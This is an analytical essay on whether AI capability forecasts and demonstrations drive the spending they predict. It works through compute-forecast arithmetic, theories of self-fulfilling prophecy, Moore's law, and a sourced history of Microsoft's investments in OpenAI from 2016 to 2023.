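# Reflexivity in AI forecasting, when predictions and demonstrations drive the spending they forecast

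## How a forecast of AI spending can change the spending

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability often start from computation, the arithmetic operations that developers run on specialised chips to train a model. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A forecaster can therefore estimate what developers will spend on their largest training run in a future year, calculate how much computation the money will buy, and compare the result with a guess at how much the ability requires. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report is the best-known forecast of this type.

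Most forecasters treat AI spending as an input set outside their forecasting model, much as an engineer treats the strength of gravity. But the people who decide how much to spend on AI read many of the same research papers as the forecasters and look at what the last expensive AI model could do, and some of them read the forecasts. Reflexivity is this two-way dependence between what people expect and what happens because they act on it.

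### The standard forecast, with numbers

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, equals spending on the run multiplied by operations per dollar. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach the same performance, as researchers find more efficient methods. Multiplying training compute by the accumulated gains from algorithmic progress gives effective compute, which the forecaster compares with the requirement.

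Suppose the largest run today costs $100 million and a dollar buys 10^18 operations, so the run uses 10^26 operations. Each year, spending grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or a little more than triples. Operations per dollar grow by 0.15 orders of magnitude, and algorithmic progress adds 0.35. Because the quantities multiply, their orders of magnitude add, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the requirement is 10^30 operations with today's algorithms, developers reach it in year four.

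| Year | Spending on the largest run | Operations per dollar | Training compute | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1 | 10^26 |
| 1 | $320 million | 1.4 × 10^18 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 2.2 | 10^27 |
| 2 | $1 billion | 2.0 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 5 | 10^28 |
| 3 | $3.2 billion | 2.8 × 10^18 | 8.9 × 10^27 | 11 | 10^29 |
| 4 | $10 billion | 4.0 × 10^18 | 4.0 × 10^28 | 25 | 10^30 |

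These numbers are all assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, though the resulting growth in training compute (about 4.5 times a year) is realistic. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. On that trend, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models when the report came out, and the clusters of chips for training them would cost around $200 billion to buy. Epoch AI expects the amortised cost of developing a single model to be in the billions, so a forecaster has to specify which of the two costs "spending" means. In the table, it means the cost of the run.

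In this example, half of the growth in effective compute comes from people deciding to spend more. If they kept spending at $100 million, the same calculation would give eight years instead of four.

Nobody knows the growth rates exactly, so forecasters commonly run a Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a range for each input, and a computer draws one value from every range, calculates the year in which effective compute passes the requirement, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast is the spread of the resulting dates. If spending growth could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, a run that draws 0.3 reaches the requirement after five years, and a run that draws 0.7 reaches it after three years and four months. If the requirement varies as well, a run that combines slow spending growth with a requirement of 10^32 takes seven and a half years.

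Even when spending is drawn at random, it is an exogenous input, meaning that the modeller fixes or draws its path without regard to anything else in the model. Once a run has drawn 0.5, spending grows by 0.5 every year, whether the simulated AI model of year two is impressive or poor. The path of an endogenous input depends on other quantities in the model, such as capability or expectations. The modeller might let spending growth rise to 0.7 after an impressive year-two model and drop to 0.3 after a poor one. Developers would then reach the requirement after three years and eight months in the good case and after four and a half years in the bad one.

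### From a result to a budget and back

The loop that an endogenous input is meant to capture starts with a piece of evidence, which may be a scaling law or a demonstration. A scaling law is an empirical formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. A demonstration is a result, shown publicly or privately, that changes what observers think is possible. In *AI's Scale*, the sociologist MacKenzie (2026) describes an early demonstration. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network running on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate 40 percent lower than its best conventional rival. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described how language models improved smoothly with scale and reported "no signs of deviation" from the trend at large sizes.

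Evidence like this changes the return an investor expects from a larger training run. A scaling law lets anyone funding a run ten times bigger estimate the gain beforehand, rather than bet that a bigger network will work better at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that one can "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains".

Turning the money into a trained model then takes time, because developers must order chips, put up buildings and find electricity. One gas plant under construction in Pennsylvania, among many being built to meet demand from data centres, will generate 4.4 gigawatts, more than Scotland uses at its winter peak. The delay between deciding to spend and having the model is called the lead time. Because of it, the construction an outsider counts this year reflects what people believed when they decided to spend.

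Finally, the developer trains the larger model and people see what it can do. The capability surprise is the difference between the capability the model shows and what people expected from its compute. A positive surprise raises expected returns again, and a negative one lowers them. How much each round affects the next depends on the response strength, which is how much spending growth changes for a given surprise.

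The loop can level off on its own. In the same post, Altman described a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step in capability requires multiplying spending by the same factor. Suppose that a tenfold increase in spending buys one step, and that each step persuades investors to raise spending by another half an order of magnitude. That increase buys half a step, which brings in another quarter of an order of magnitude, and so on. The increases add up to two orders of magnitude, so an initial tenfold increase becomes a hundredfold one. If investors responded to each step with a full tenfold increase, the increases would never shrink, and only something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips or power, would stop them.

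A good surprise, as defined above, can also threaten investment. Early in 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek showed a successful language model that it had developed with far fewer resources than its American rivals used. MacKenzie counts this as an event that briefly threatened to burst the investment boom. Presumably investors reasoned that expensive hardware is worth less if good models can be developed cheaply. A modeller who assumes that better models always bring in more money would predict the wrong direction of the effect here. Developers also have motives that depend little on the last model's performance. MacKenzie mentions the widespread belief that the winner will take the whole market, and the hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to general intelligence.

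Epoch AI uses the feedback loop to justify its spending forecast but doesn't include it in the calculation. It extrapolates investment from the recent trend and argues that investment will probably continue because the capabilities the compute will make possible have large economic value. It also lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. This is a fair defence of a central forecast, but it gives no way to estimate what would happen to spending in 2029 if the 2027 models are disappointing.

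### Merton and Soros

The general idea is older than AI. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described a fictional solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the next day it is insolvent. A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, starts as a false belief and causes behaviour that makes the belief true. He observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, whereas public predictions about human affairs become part of the situation they describe. He also warned that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along, which applies to anyone who scores a forecast of AI spending against the spending that followed. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes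 the prophecy fail.

The investor George Soros based a theory of financial markets on a similar idea. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (2014), he gives thinking two functions: people try to understand the world (the cognitive function) and to change it to their advantage (the manipulative function). When both operate at once, neither has an independent variable, because each starts from what the other is changing. Altman's sentence about predictable gains is a good example of both functions, because it reports an empirical regularity and his company needs the money.

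Soros's main objection to standard finance is that prices can alter the earnings they are supposed to reflect. A company with an inflated share price can issue new shares at that price to raise its earnings per share, at least for a while. In the same way, an AI developer that raises capital at a high valuation can afford a larger training run, and the resulting model may make the valuation look sensible. Soros calls feedback negative when it brings beliefs and reality closer together and positive when it drives them apart. He describes a bubble as a real trend and a misconception about it that reinforce each other until the gap between belief and reality becomes too wide to ignore.

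This vocabulary is useful, but it gives a forecaster little to compute with. Soros admits that a great deal depends on whether anyone can model reflexive feedback properly, and that his own account identifies changes of trend but not their timing.

### Three relations that look alike

If forecasts of AI spending and actual AI spending rise together, at least three causal explanations are possible, and they require different models.

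Forecasts and spending can rise together without either causing the other. Forecasters and investors may both read the scaling-law paper and conclude that larger runs will pay off. Epoch AI notes that its projections agree with current investment and with the capital spending plans of the firms that build AI clusters. This agreement supports the projections, but less than agreement between independent estimates would, since the builders have presumably studied the same trends.

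Whether scaling keeps working affects both how fast spending grows and how much compute a given ability will turn out to need, so a forecasting model should treat the two as correlated. If a modeller draws them separately, some simulated futures will have investors pouring in money after scaling has stopped working. Drawing them jointly, so that fast spending tends to come with a low compute requirement, avoids this.

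In the capability story, spending buys capability, and the capability, once people see it, brings in more spending. OpenAI's early history fits this pattern. According to MacKenzie, its researchers used a series of ever larger language models to check that scale worked, and the results supported the next increase in scale. The first rounds of spending came before that evidence, though, and rested on the founders' untested belief in scale, which Altman has described as close to religious. To model this loop, the modeller needs a response rule, a formula that sets next year's spending growth from the capability surprise, with a lead time before the money becomes a trained model.

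In the remaining explanation, the published forecast itself changes the spending. Someone reads that laboratories will spend $10 billion on a training run in four years, concludes that $3 billion will not be competitive, and budgets more. This differs from correlated inputs and a response to capability because the publication causes the change. The forecaster therefore needs a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted. If a forecast of $10 billion leads laboratories to spend $12 billion, the forecast was wrong, and a forecast of $12 billion may be wrong too, since laboratories would react to that as well.

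Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes such cases by asking what would have happened had the belief been different. An insolvent bank fails whatever its depositors think. If a bank fails only because its depositors think it will, a different belief would have saved it. To apply this test to AI spending, one can imagine removing the forecast but leaving the research and the models unchanged. Spending would change only if investors were responding to the forecast. It would stay the same if the forecast and the spending were both based on the same evidence, or if investors were responding only to capability. To isolate the response to capability, one would have to imagine changing this year's spending and ask whether the resulting model changes later budgets.

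Biggs adds a second condition for a true self-fulfilling prophecy, that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand the process and believe they are only observing facts. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this is the reason, so Biggs does not count the practice as a self-fulfilling prophecy. By this definition, a laboratory that knowingly matches its rivals' announced budgets is following something more like a convention, while an investor who takes rising spending as independent proof that the forecasters were right is taking part in a self-fulfilling prophecy.

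### Moore's law as a target

The best-documented case of a technology forecast that changed the spending behind it comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted five points showing that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He extended the line for ten years, from about 60 components to about 65,000, and in 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, he said that his law had in one respect become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and put in the effort to do so. He thought the curve had especially helped Japanese manufacturers, who could at last see where the industry was heading. Staying on it was expensive. Intel alone was spending about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1997,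 which he estimated was around a tenth of the industry's total.

Moore may have understated his own part. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, he designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and then international road maps around it. An equipment supplier has little reason to invest in next-generation machines unless it expects chipmakers to want them on a particular date, and the chipmakers are waiting for the machines. A published forecast could therefore increase spending by giving suppliers and chipmakers the same date to plan for.

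Moore's law is weaker evidence for the accuracy of such forecasts than people often think. Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) agrees that firms turned its predictions into production goals, but shows that it stayed accurate partly because people kept revising it. They changed the rate, and on the graph they replaced microprocessors, which would have fallen below the line, with memory chips, which had the highest density. In 1975 Moore correctly predicted the new, slower rate, but he expected growth to slow to it over about five years because he was counting on a new type of memory. That memory failed, and the slowdown came almost at once.

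MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a study of how economic theory affected financial markets, distinguishes these effects more carefully. The weakest is that practitioners use a theory. A stronger one is that using it changes what happens. Stronger still, using the theory may make the world more like the theory's description of it, or less like it. MacKenzie calls the second outcome counterperformativity. In AI, an analyst may quote a spending forecast in a report to clients with no further effect. A laboratory may order more chips because of the forecast, and if enough laboratories do so, spending may converge on the published figure. A government alarmed by the figure may instead restrict large training runs, in which case the forecast has helped make itself wrong.

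MacKenzie's central example is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. *Constructing a market, performing theory*, a history of the Chicago options exchange, argues that the formula succeeded empirically because markets changed to fit its assumptions and traders used it. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, examines the reverse case, in which using a model creates conditions that contradict it.

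There are limits to what a theory can make true. MacKenzie argues that if the option formula had contained an algebraic mistake that doubled its prices, traders who relied on it would have lost money and abandoned it. A similar limit should apply to forecasts of AI capability. Investors can make a spending forecast come true by spending, but a capability forecast comes true only if the model works. A reflexive spending forecast can therefore look accurate for as long as investors are patient, even if the capability forecast that justified it is wrong.

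People dispute whether published AI forecasts have had any such influence. Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, objected on these grounds to *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with Jessica, she said one of its co-authors had replied that they did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but did not expect to have much influence. Huang thought he underestimated his influence. Neither side offered evidence that anyone's budget had changed.

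Evidence that a forecast changed people's behaviour is hard to find even in finance, where the records are far better. MacKenzie suggests comparing the market before and after people adopt a theory to see whether prices have moved towards it. Such a move would be consistent with influence, but prices could have moved for other reasons. In AI, the obvious other reason is that forecasters and buyers respond to the same evidence. A good scaling result will prompt forecasters to publish higher numbers and laboratories to order more chips within the same few months, so the sequence of events is weak evidence of influence unless one also knows what the buyers had read when they placed their orders.

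## Finding out whether scaling results and demonstrations moved money, 2016 to early 2023

People who decide to spend money on AI rarely publish their reasons, so it is hard to check whether a particular result caused the spending. Microsoft's funding of OpenAI is an exception because court filings include private emails in which Microsoft's executives argue about whether OpenAI is worth the money. The filings come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI. He sued the company and Altman for abandoning its non-profit mission, and Microsoft for helping them. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents.

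### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence is a document that someone involved in the decision wrote at the time, naming the result as a reason. The writer did not yet know how the investment would turn out, so could not adjust the account to fit the outcome. Private notes are better than formal memos because executives asking a board for money will use the arguments most likely to persuade the board, which may not be the ones that persuaded the executives themselves.

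Sworn testimony is somewhat weaker, because witnesses are recalling events from years ago and Microsoft's were testifying on behalf of a defendant. But courts can punish witnesses for lying, and the other side's lawyer can confront them with their old emails. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that in March 2018 he had no understanding of whether OpenAI was releasing its technology openly. GeekWire reported from the trial that Musk's lawyer then produced an earlier email in which a colleague told Scott that OpenAI was sharing its work.

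Later interviews are weaker again. An executive whose bet made a fortune will tend to remember having understood it, and podcast hosts seldom cross-examine.

Timing alone is the weakest evidence that a result prompted an investment, because so many AI results came out in these years that any investment closely followed a few of them. Dates are much more useful for ruling causes out, since a paper can't have prompted a contract signed before the paper existed.

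Even the documents in this case are incomplete. Musk's lawyers chose their exhibits to support an argument about a charity and had no particular reason to file an email about scaling laws. Many of the pages are also redacted. The lack of such an email is therefore poor evidence that nobody at Microsoft wrote one.

### Cheap computing and a refusal, 2016 to January 2018

Microsoft's interest in OpenAI began with its rivalry with Amazon. In December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his staff whether Microsoft had been invited to take part, because Amazon's cloud division was among the donors. Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds. That contract was due for renewal in September 2016, and in late August Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft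 over three years.

In a slide deck that month, Microsoft staff wrote that the deal would win a well-known customer from Amazon, publicize the graphics chips that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, was about to offer, and reach new developers and start-ups. Nadella likewise testified in 2026 that Microsoft gave OpenAI early discounts in the expectation of promotional benefits, according to Quartz (2026). No particular AI result comes up in the slides or the testimony. A forecaster would be wrong to treat this deal as investors responding to progress in deep learning, because it was more or less marketing spending.

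In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for much more. OpenAI wanted to train a system to beat the best professionals at Dota 2, a team video game, and said it needed 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips. In August Altman told Nadella that he expected the result to be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI. This is about the clearest test in the record of whether promising a demonstration brings in money.

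Microsoft declined the deal, and OpenAI took the project to Google. Altman had put the cost at around $300 million at Azure's list prices, Windows Central reported. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Nadella that the deal would make sense only if it directly produced more than $500 million in extra revenue. He accepted that Altman's and Musk's names would help Azure, but he would not "take a complete bath" to get them.

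After Microsoft refused, the project got its computing from another supplier. A study of Microsoft's budget alone would therefore show no response to the Dota proposal, even though the industry supplied the computing. Forecasting the largest training run anywhere requires looking at the whole industry.

By January 2018 Altman was looking for an expanded deal, and Brett Tanzer, the Microsoft executive handling it, was struggling to find a sponsor inside the company. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough towards general intelligence. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, suspected that the Dota work was meant to support Musk's warnings about AI by showing it crushing humans.

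Scott worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Azure on the way out, but he was not sure that preventing this was worth what OpenAI was asking. He put this worry in writing a year and a half before the first big investment, so the fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon was not enough on its own to prompt that investment.

### OpenAI's chart of training compute

In May 2018, between Microsoft's doubts and its change of mind, OpenAI published a chart that became one of the most quoted in AI forecasting. The chart, in *AI and compute* (2018), showed the estimated compute used to train well-known systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, in 2017. Where a paper gave enough detail, the researchers multiplied the operations per training example by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed,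 the days of training and the share of chip capacity they assumed was used, usually a third.

The two methods agree closely for AlexNet. Its two chips ran for about five and a half days, which gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is roughly 10^20 operations). The direct count gives 0.0054. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is good enough when the total increase was more than 300,000-fold. Training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than tenfold a year. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, the total increase would have been about sevenfold.

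OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could last several more years if there was enough economic incentive. The hardware for the largest runs then cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so spending had plenty of room to grow. The forecast thus described spending as endogenous, but OpenAI gave no rule for how the incentive would depend on results. It is also easy to reuse the doubling time without mentioning that it depended on economic incentive.

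An addendum to the post contains some evidence against a strong feedback loop. OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that before 2012 training compute had doubled about every two years. Booms and busts in AI funding had apparently made little difference to that rate. One possible reason is that training runs were so small that funding rarely limited them. The data also left out expert systems, the hand-written rule-based programs that attracted much of the earlier investment. Either way, those decades are a poor guide to how strongly compute responds to funding when a single run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

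The Microsoft emails that GeekWire describes do not connect this chart to a budget. The forecast was also not self-fulfilling, at least at first. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a later forum post, the compute of the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings.

### The first billion, 2019

On 12 June 2019 Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, about OpenAI. The email became public through the American government's antitrust case against Google. In *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, Confino (2024) credited the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. The exchange, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), is four pages long and mostly redacted, but the legible parts are unusually clear about causes.

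Scott wrote that it had been a mistake to be highly dismissive of the AI laboratories while they were competing to build the best game-playing system. He became more worried when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. His example was BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. Microsoft's engineers had the design for the large version, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), but still needed about six months to train it because their infrastructure was inadequate. Google meanwhile had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models. Google Search had just improved by ten percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked. Scott concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

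Nadella replied that evening, copying in his finance chief, Amy Hood. He called it a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this". This is very strong evidence because the person with the power to decide gave his reason privately, before the outcome was known. Scott's account has stayed the same. According to the notes for a later Sequoia Capital podcast, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, the BERT paper convinced him that Microsoft was moving too slowly.

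So Google's demonstration did move money, and the money went to OpenAI. It isn't clear that BERT did better than people had expected from its compute, but Scott was alarmed that a competitor could train and use a model that Microsoft could barely reproduce. A modeller who makes spending depend only on the capability of the best model would miss this, so the formula probably also needs to include the gap between the leader and the other firms.

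Scott and Hood asked the board for $1 billion the same month. In the memo they argued that Google had pulled ahead and that building a rival programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". They also wanted what Scott called a frontier AI workload, a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what Azure needed to build. In July Hood wrote to Nadella and Scott that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make more from Azure revenue than from its share of OpenAI's profits. Cloud revenue is therefore nearly as well documented a motive as fear of Google.

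Gates opposed the deal, though accounts of his reasons differ a little. Nadella testified in his deposition that Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a 2025 interview in which Nadella remembered Gates telling him that he would "burn this billion dollars". Gates may well have said both, but the deposition is the better source. By that account, they disagreed about who should do the work, not about whether AI was worth paying for.

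A change in OpenAI's legal structure also helped bring about Microsoft's 2019 investment. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit, so Microsoft could get publicity and a customer from it but not a stake. By 2019 OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm that offered investors capped returns. For its $1 billion Microsoft got a share in that arm, exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial licence to its technology, an option to invest a second billion and an effective veto over major decisions.

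Microsoft wanted publicity for Azure and feared Amazon in both January 2018 and June 2019, so neither motive can easily explain why it changed its mind. Between those dates, BERT appeared, OpenAI turned from games to language, and OpenAI adopted a structure that let investors buy a share. The documents don't show which of these changes mattered most. Presumably Microsoft would not have paid a billion dollars for a share in a laboratory focused on Dota, and it could not have bought a share at all without the new structure.

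A forecaster should not count Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI as spending on training. Fortune (2019) reported when the deal was announced that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, so some of the money would return to Microsoft. OpenAI would also spread it over salaries, experiments and several models.

### What the scaling-law paper measured

Six months after the deal, in January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which reported the measurements people usually mean by scaling laws in language models. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained many language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They then tested each model on text it had not seen. At every point in the text, the model gives a probability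 to each possible next token. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a 10 percent chance would have a loss of 2.3.

When the researchers chose the best model size for each compute budget, the loss L followed a simple formula:

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

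Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. The exponent, 0.050, sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The table shows the formula's results for a few budgets.

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. The returns diminish steeply, but the relation was remarkably regular, holding over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually.

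They also worked out how to divide a budget. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data only as compute to the power 0.27. Someone with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about five times bigger on not quite twice the text. (DeepMind researchers revised this advice in 2022, in favour of much more data.)

Someone setting a budget can use the paper to estimate the returns on spending, but it measures those returns as reductions in loss, and no customer pays for an 11 percent lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues did not try to determine whether a lower loss would make a model more useful.

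### What Altman can have shown Nadella in 2019

In interviews, Nadella has given scaling a larger part in the 2019 decision than it has in the emails. At a venture capital firm's annual meeting, according to Madrona's podcast *Inside Microsoft's AI Bet* (2025), he praised OpenAI for being willing to go all in on scaling laws and said the first paper he read was on that subject. The automatic transcript gives its author as "Elian Dario", presumably Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both senior researchers at OpenAI. In Latent Space's podcast *Satya Nadella* (2026), he recalled getting excited by "the scaling laws paper" and said the partnership came about when OpenAI proposed to put a lot of compute into transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

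The story that Altman brought the paper with him comes from TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), a written summary of an October 2025 interview with the technology talk show TBPN. According to the summary, Altman returned to Nadella in 2019 and cited the scaling-laws paper, by Amodei and Sutskever, as evidence that large language models could work.

He can't have cited the published paper, which came out six months after the companies announced the deal. Amodei is one of its authors, but Sutskever is not. In TBPN's abridged transcript, Nadella names no paper. He recalls Altman coming to him in 2019 and saying "we think this scaling stuff works". The show may have cut a mention of a paper, since the digest names the same two people Nadella seems to have named seven months earlier. If he did mention one, Nadella was either combining events from different times or remembering an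 unpublished document.

Altman had something to show, since OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. Tom Brown, who led much of the engineering of its successor, GPT-3, discussed both models in an August 2020 talk, *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*. He said GPT-2 was terrible at tasks such as translation and summarising, but its larger versions were less terrible than its smaller ones, which amounted to a rough prediction without much evidence behind it. While GPT-3 was getting started, a separate group of mostly physicists began developing the scaling laws.

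Brown gave no month for this. Kaplan and colleagues trained on web links from no later than October 2018, and their largest models were about the size of GPT-2, so some of their curves could have existed by spring 2019. Altman most likely made the argument in person, with GPT-2 and possibly some early plots to support it.

Nadella also testified in his deposition that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. This testimony is better evidence than the podcasts, and it makes belief in OpenAI's direction, and so probably in scaling, one cause of the first billion dollars. The evidence for that cause is weaker than the evidence for fear of Google or hope of Azure revenue, and the published scaling law was not a cause.

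### GPT-3

The scaling law's best-documented effect on spending was inside OpenAI. Brown called himself an end consumer of the work and said many of its plots informed how his team built GPT-3. He compared the law to a production function, which in economics relates inputs to output. He said its predictions, together with the hints from GPT-2, persuaded OpenAI to pay for a training run two orders of magnitude larger. He later corrected this to three orders of magnitude in compute and two in model size.

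This was a talk by a participant within months of the event, so it falls somewhere between a document of the time and a later interview. It can also be checked against the size of GPT-3. Under the rule that model size should grow as compute to the power 0.73, a thousand times the compute calls for about 155 times the parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, reports 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. That is close, given that Brown was rounding to the nearest power of ten.

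OpenAI was still taking a risk. Brown had thought there was about a 60 percent chance that the curve would continue to GPT-3's size, while the physicists were more confident. Training the model on 300 billion tokens of text took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, based on Kaplan's approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Brown described the model as extremely expensive to train and to run.

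The money to train GPT-3 already existed. Scott testified that Microsoft and OpenAI built their first AI supercomputer within six months of their 2019 deal, and that OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on it. Microsoft had paid largely because of Google and Azure, and the scaling law helped OpenAI decide that the best use of the machine was to train one enormous language model. A forecaster predicting the size of the largest training run has to consider both Microsoft's decision to pay and OpenAI's decision about how to use the machine, since the same total budget could have gone to many medium-sized runs.

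GPT-3 demonstrated that lower loss meant better performance on most tasks, which the scaling law had not shown. Loss kept falling roughly as predicted. Averaged across 42 benchmarks, larger models also gained more from seeing a few worked examples in their prompt, a skill researchers call in-context learning. But GPT-3 did no better than guessing when judging whether one sentence followed from another.

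Microsoft licensed GPT-3 exclusively in September 2020.

### From GPT-3 to $10 billion

In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to another $2 billion. GPT-3 is the obvious explanation and may be the right one, but the evidence for it is mostly timing. GeekWire quotes one email about the talks, from February 2021, in which Altman offered Microsoft's team better terms and said he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", which points to product sales. Microsoft had also held an option on a second billion since 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so it may have planned part of the new investment from the start.

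Nadella told the Madrona audience that he began to build real conviction when he first saw Codex, a descendant of GPT-3, completing computer code, but he gave no date. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a preview of its Codex-based programming assistant, Copilot, in June 2021, so he could have seen Codex at work either before or after he signed in March. His recollection is still plausible, because Microsoft's executives had been unmoved by a proposal to win at Dota, while writing code was its engineers' daily work.

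Neither company disclosed the 2021 round until January 2023, so press releases show no Microsoft investment for three and a half years and then a jump. This is a serious problem for statistical work that matches spending announcements with model releases, because a company can decide to invest long before it announces the investment.

In 2022, product sales became an explicit condition of further Microsoft investment in OpenAI. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her reaching it was important for keeping Microsoft's investments coming. Altman had told employees that, according to Nadella and Scott, OpenAI had to hit the target to justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. This evidence is hearsay, since Murati was recording Altman's account of what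 Microsoft wanted. But she wrote it down at the time, confirmed it under oath and had no obvious reason to invent it, and OpenAI did expand its sales team.

By then, Nadella was worried about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. In an April 2022 email, which GeekWire reported from the trial, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with most of the power. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so backing OpenAI meant taking scarce machines away from its own AI teams. He called the decision a "one-way door". This helps explain why Microsoft kept paying and insisted on rights to the technology. A company that has given up its own programme can't easily stop funding its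 supplier after one disappointing model, so its spending may respond less to bad news than to good.

ChatGPT did not start the talks that led to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and it probably did not determine the size of the deal. The companies began negotiating in the summer of 2022, while OpenAI was still building ChatGPT, and the figure of up to $10 billion also dates from that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months. Microsoft made the investment, the largest in this history, in late January 2023. Judged by these dates alone, this would be the most convincing case of a demonstration attracting investment.

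ChatGPT's popularity could still have affected whether and when Microsoft signed. Nadella told TBPN that Microsoft had fully committed the $13 billion total of its three investments before ChatGPT took off. That seems a little too simple, because in January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still sending the board a memo that projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion. Directors presumably still had some choice then, and ChatGPT's popularity can only have made approval easier. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also dates the target to planning documents from early 2023. Nadella testified that the return could as easily have been zero.

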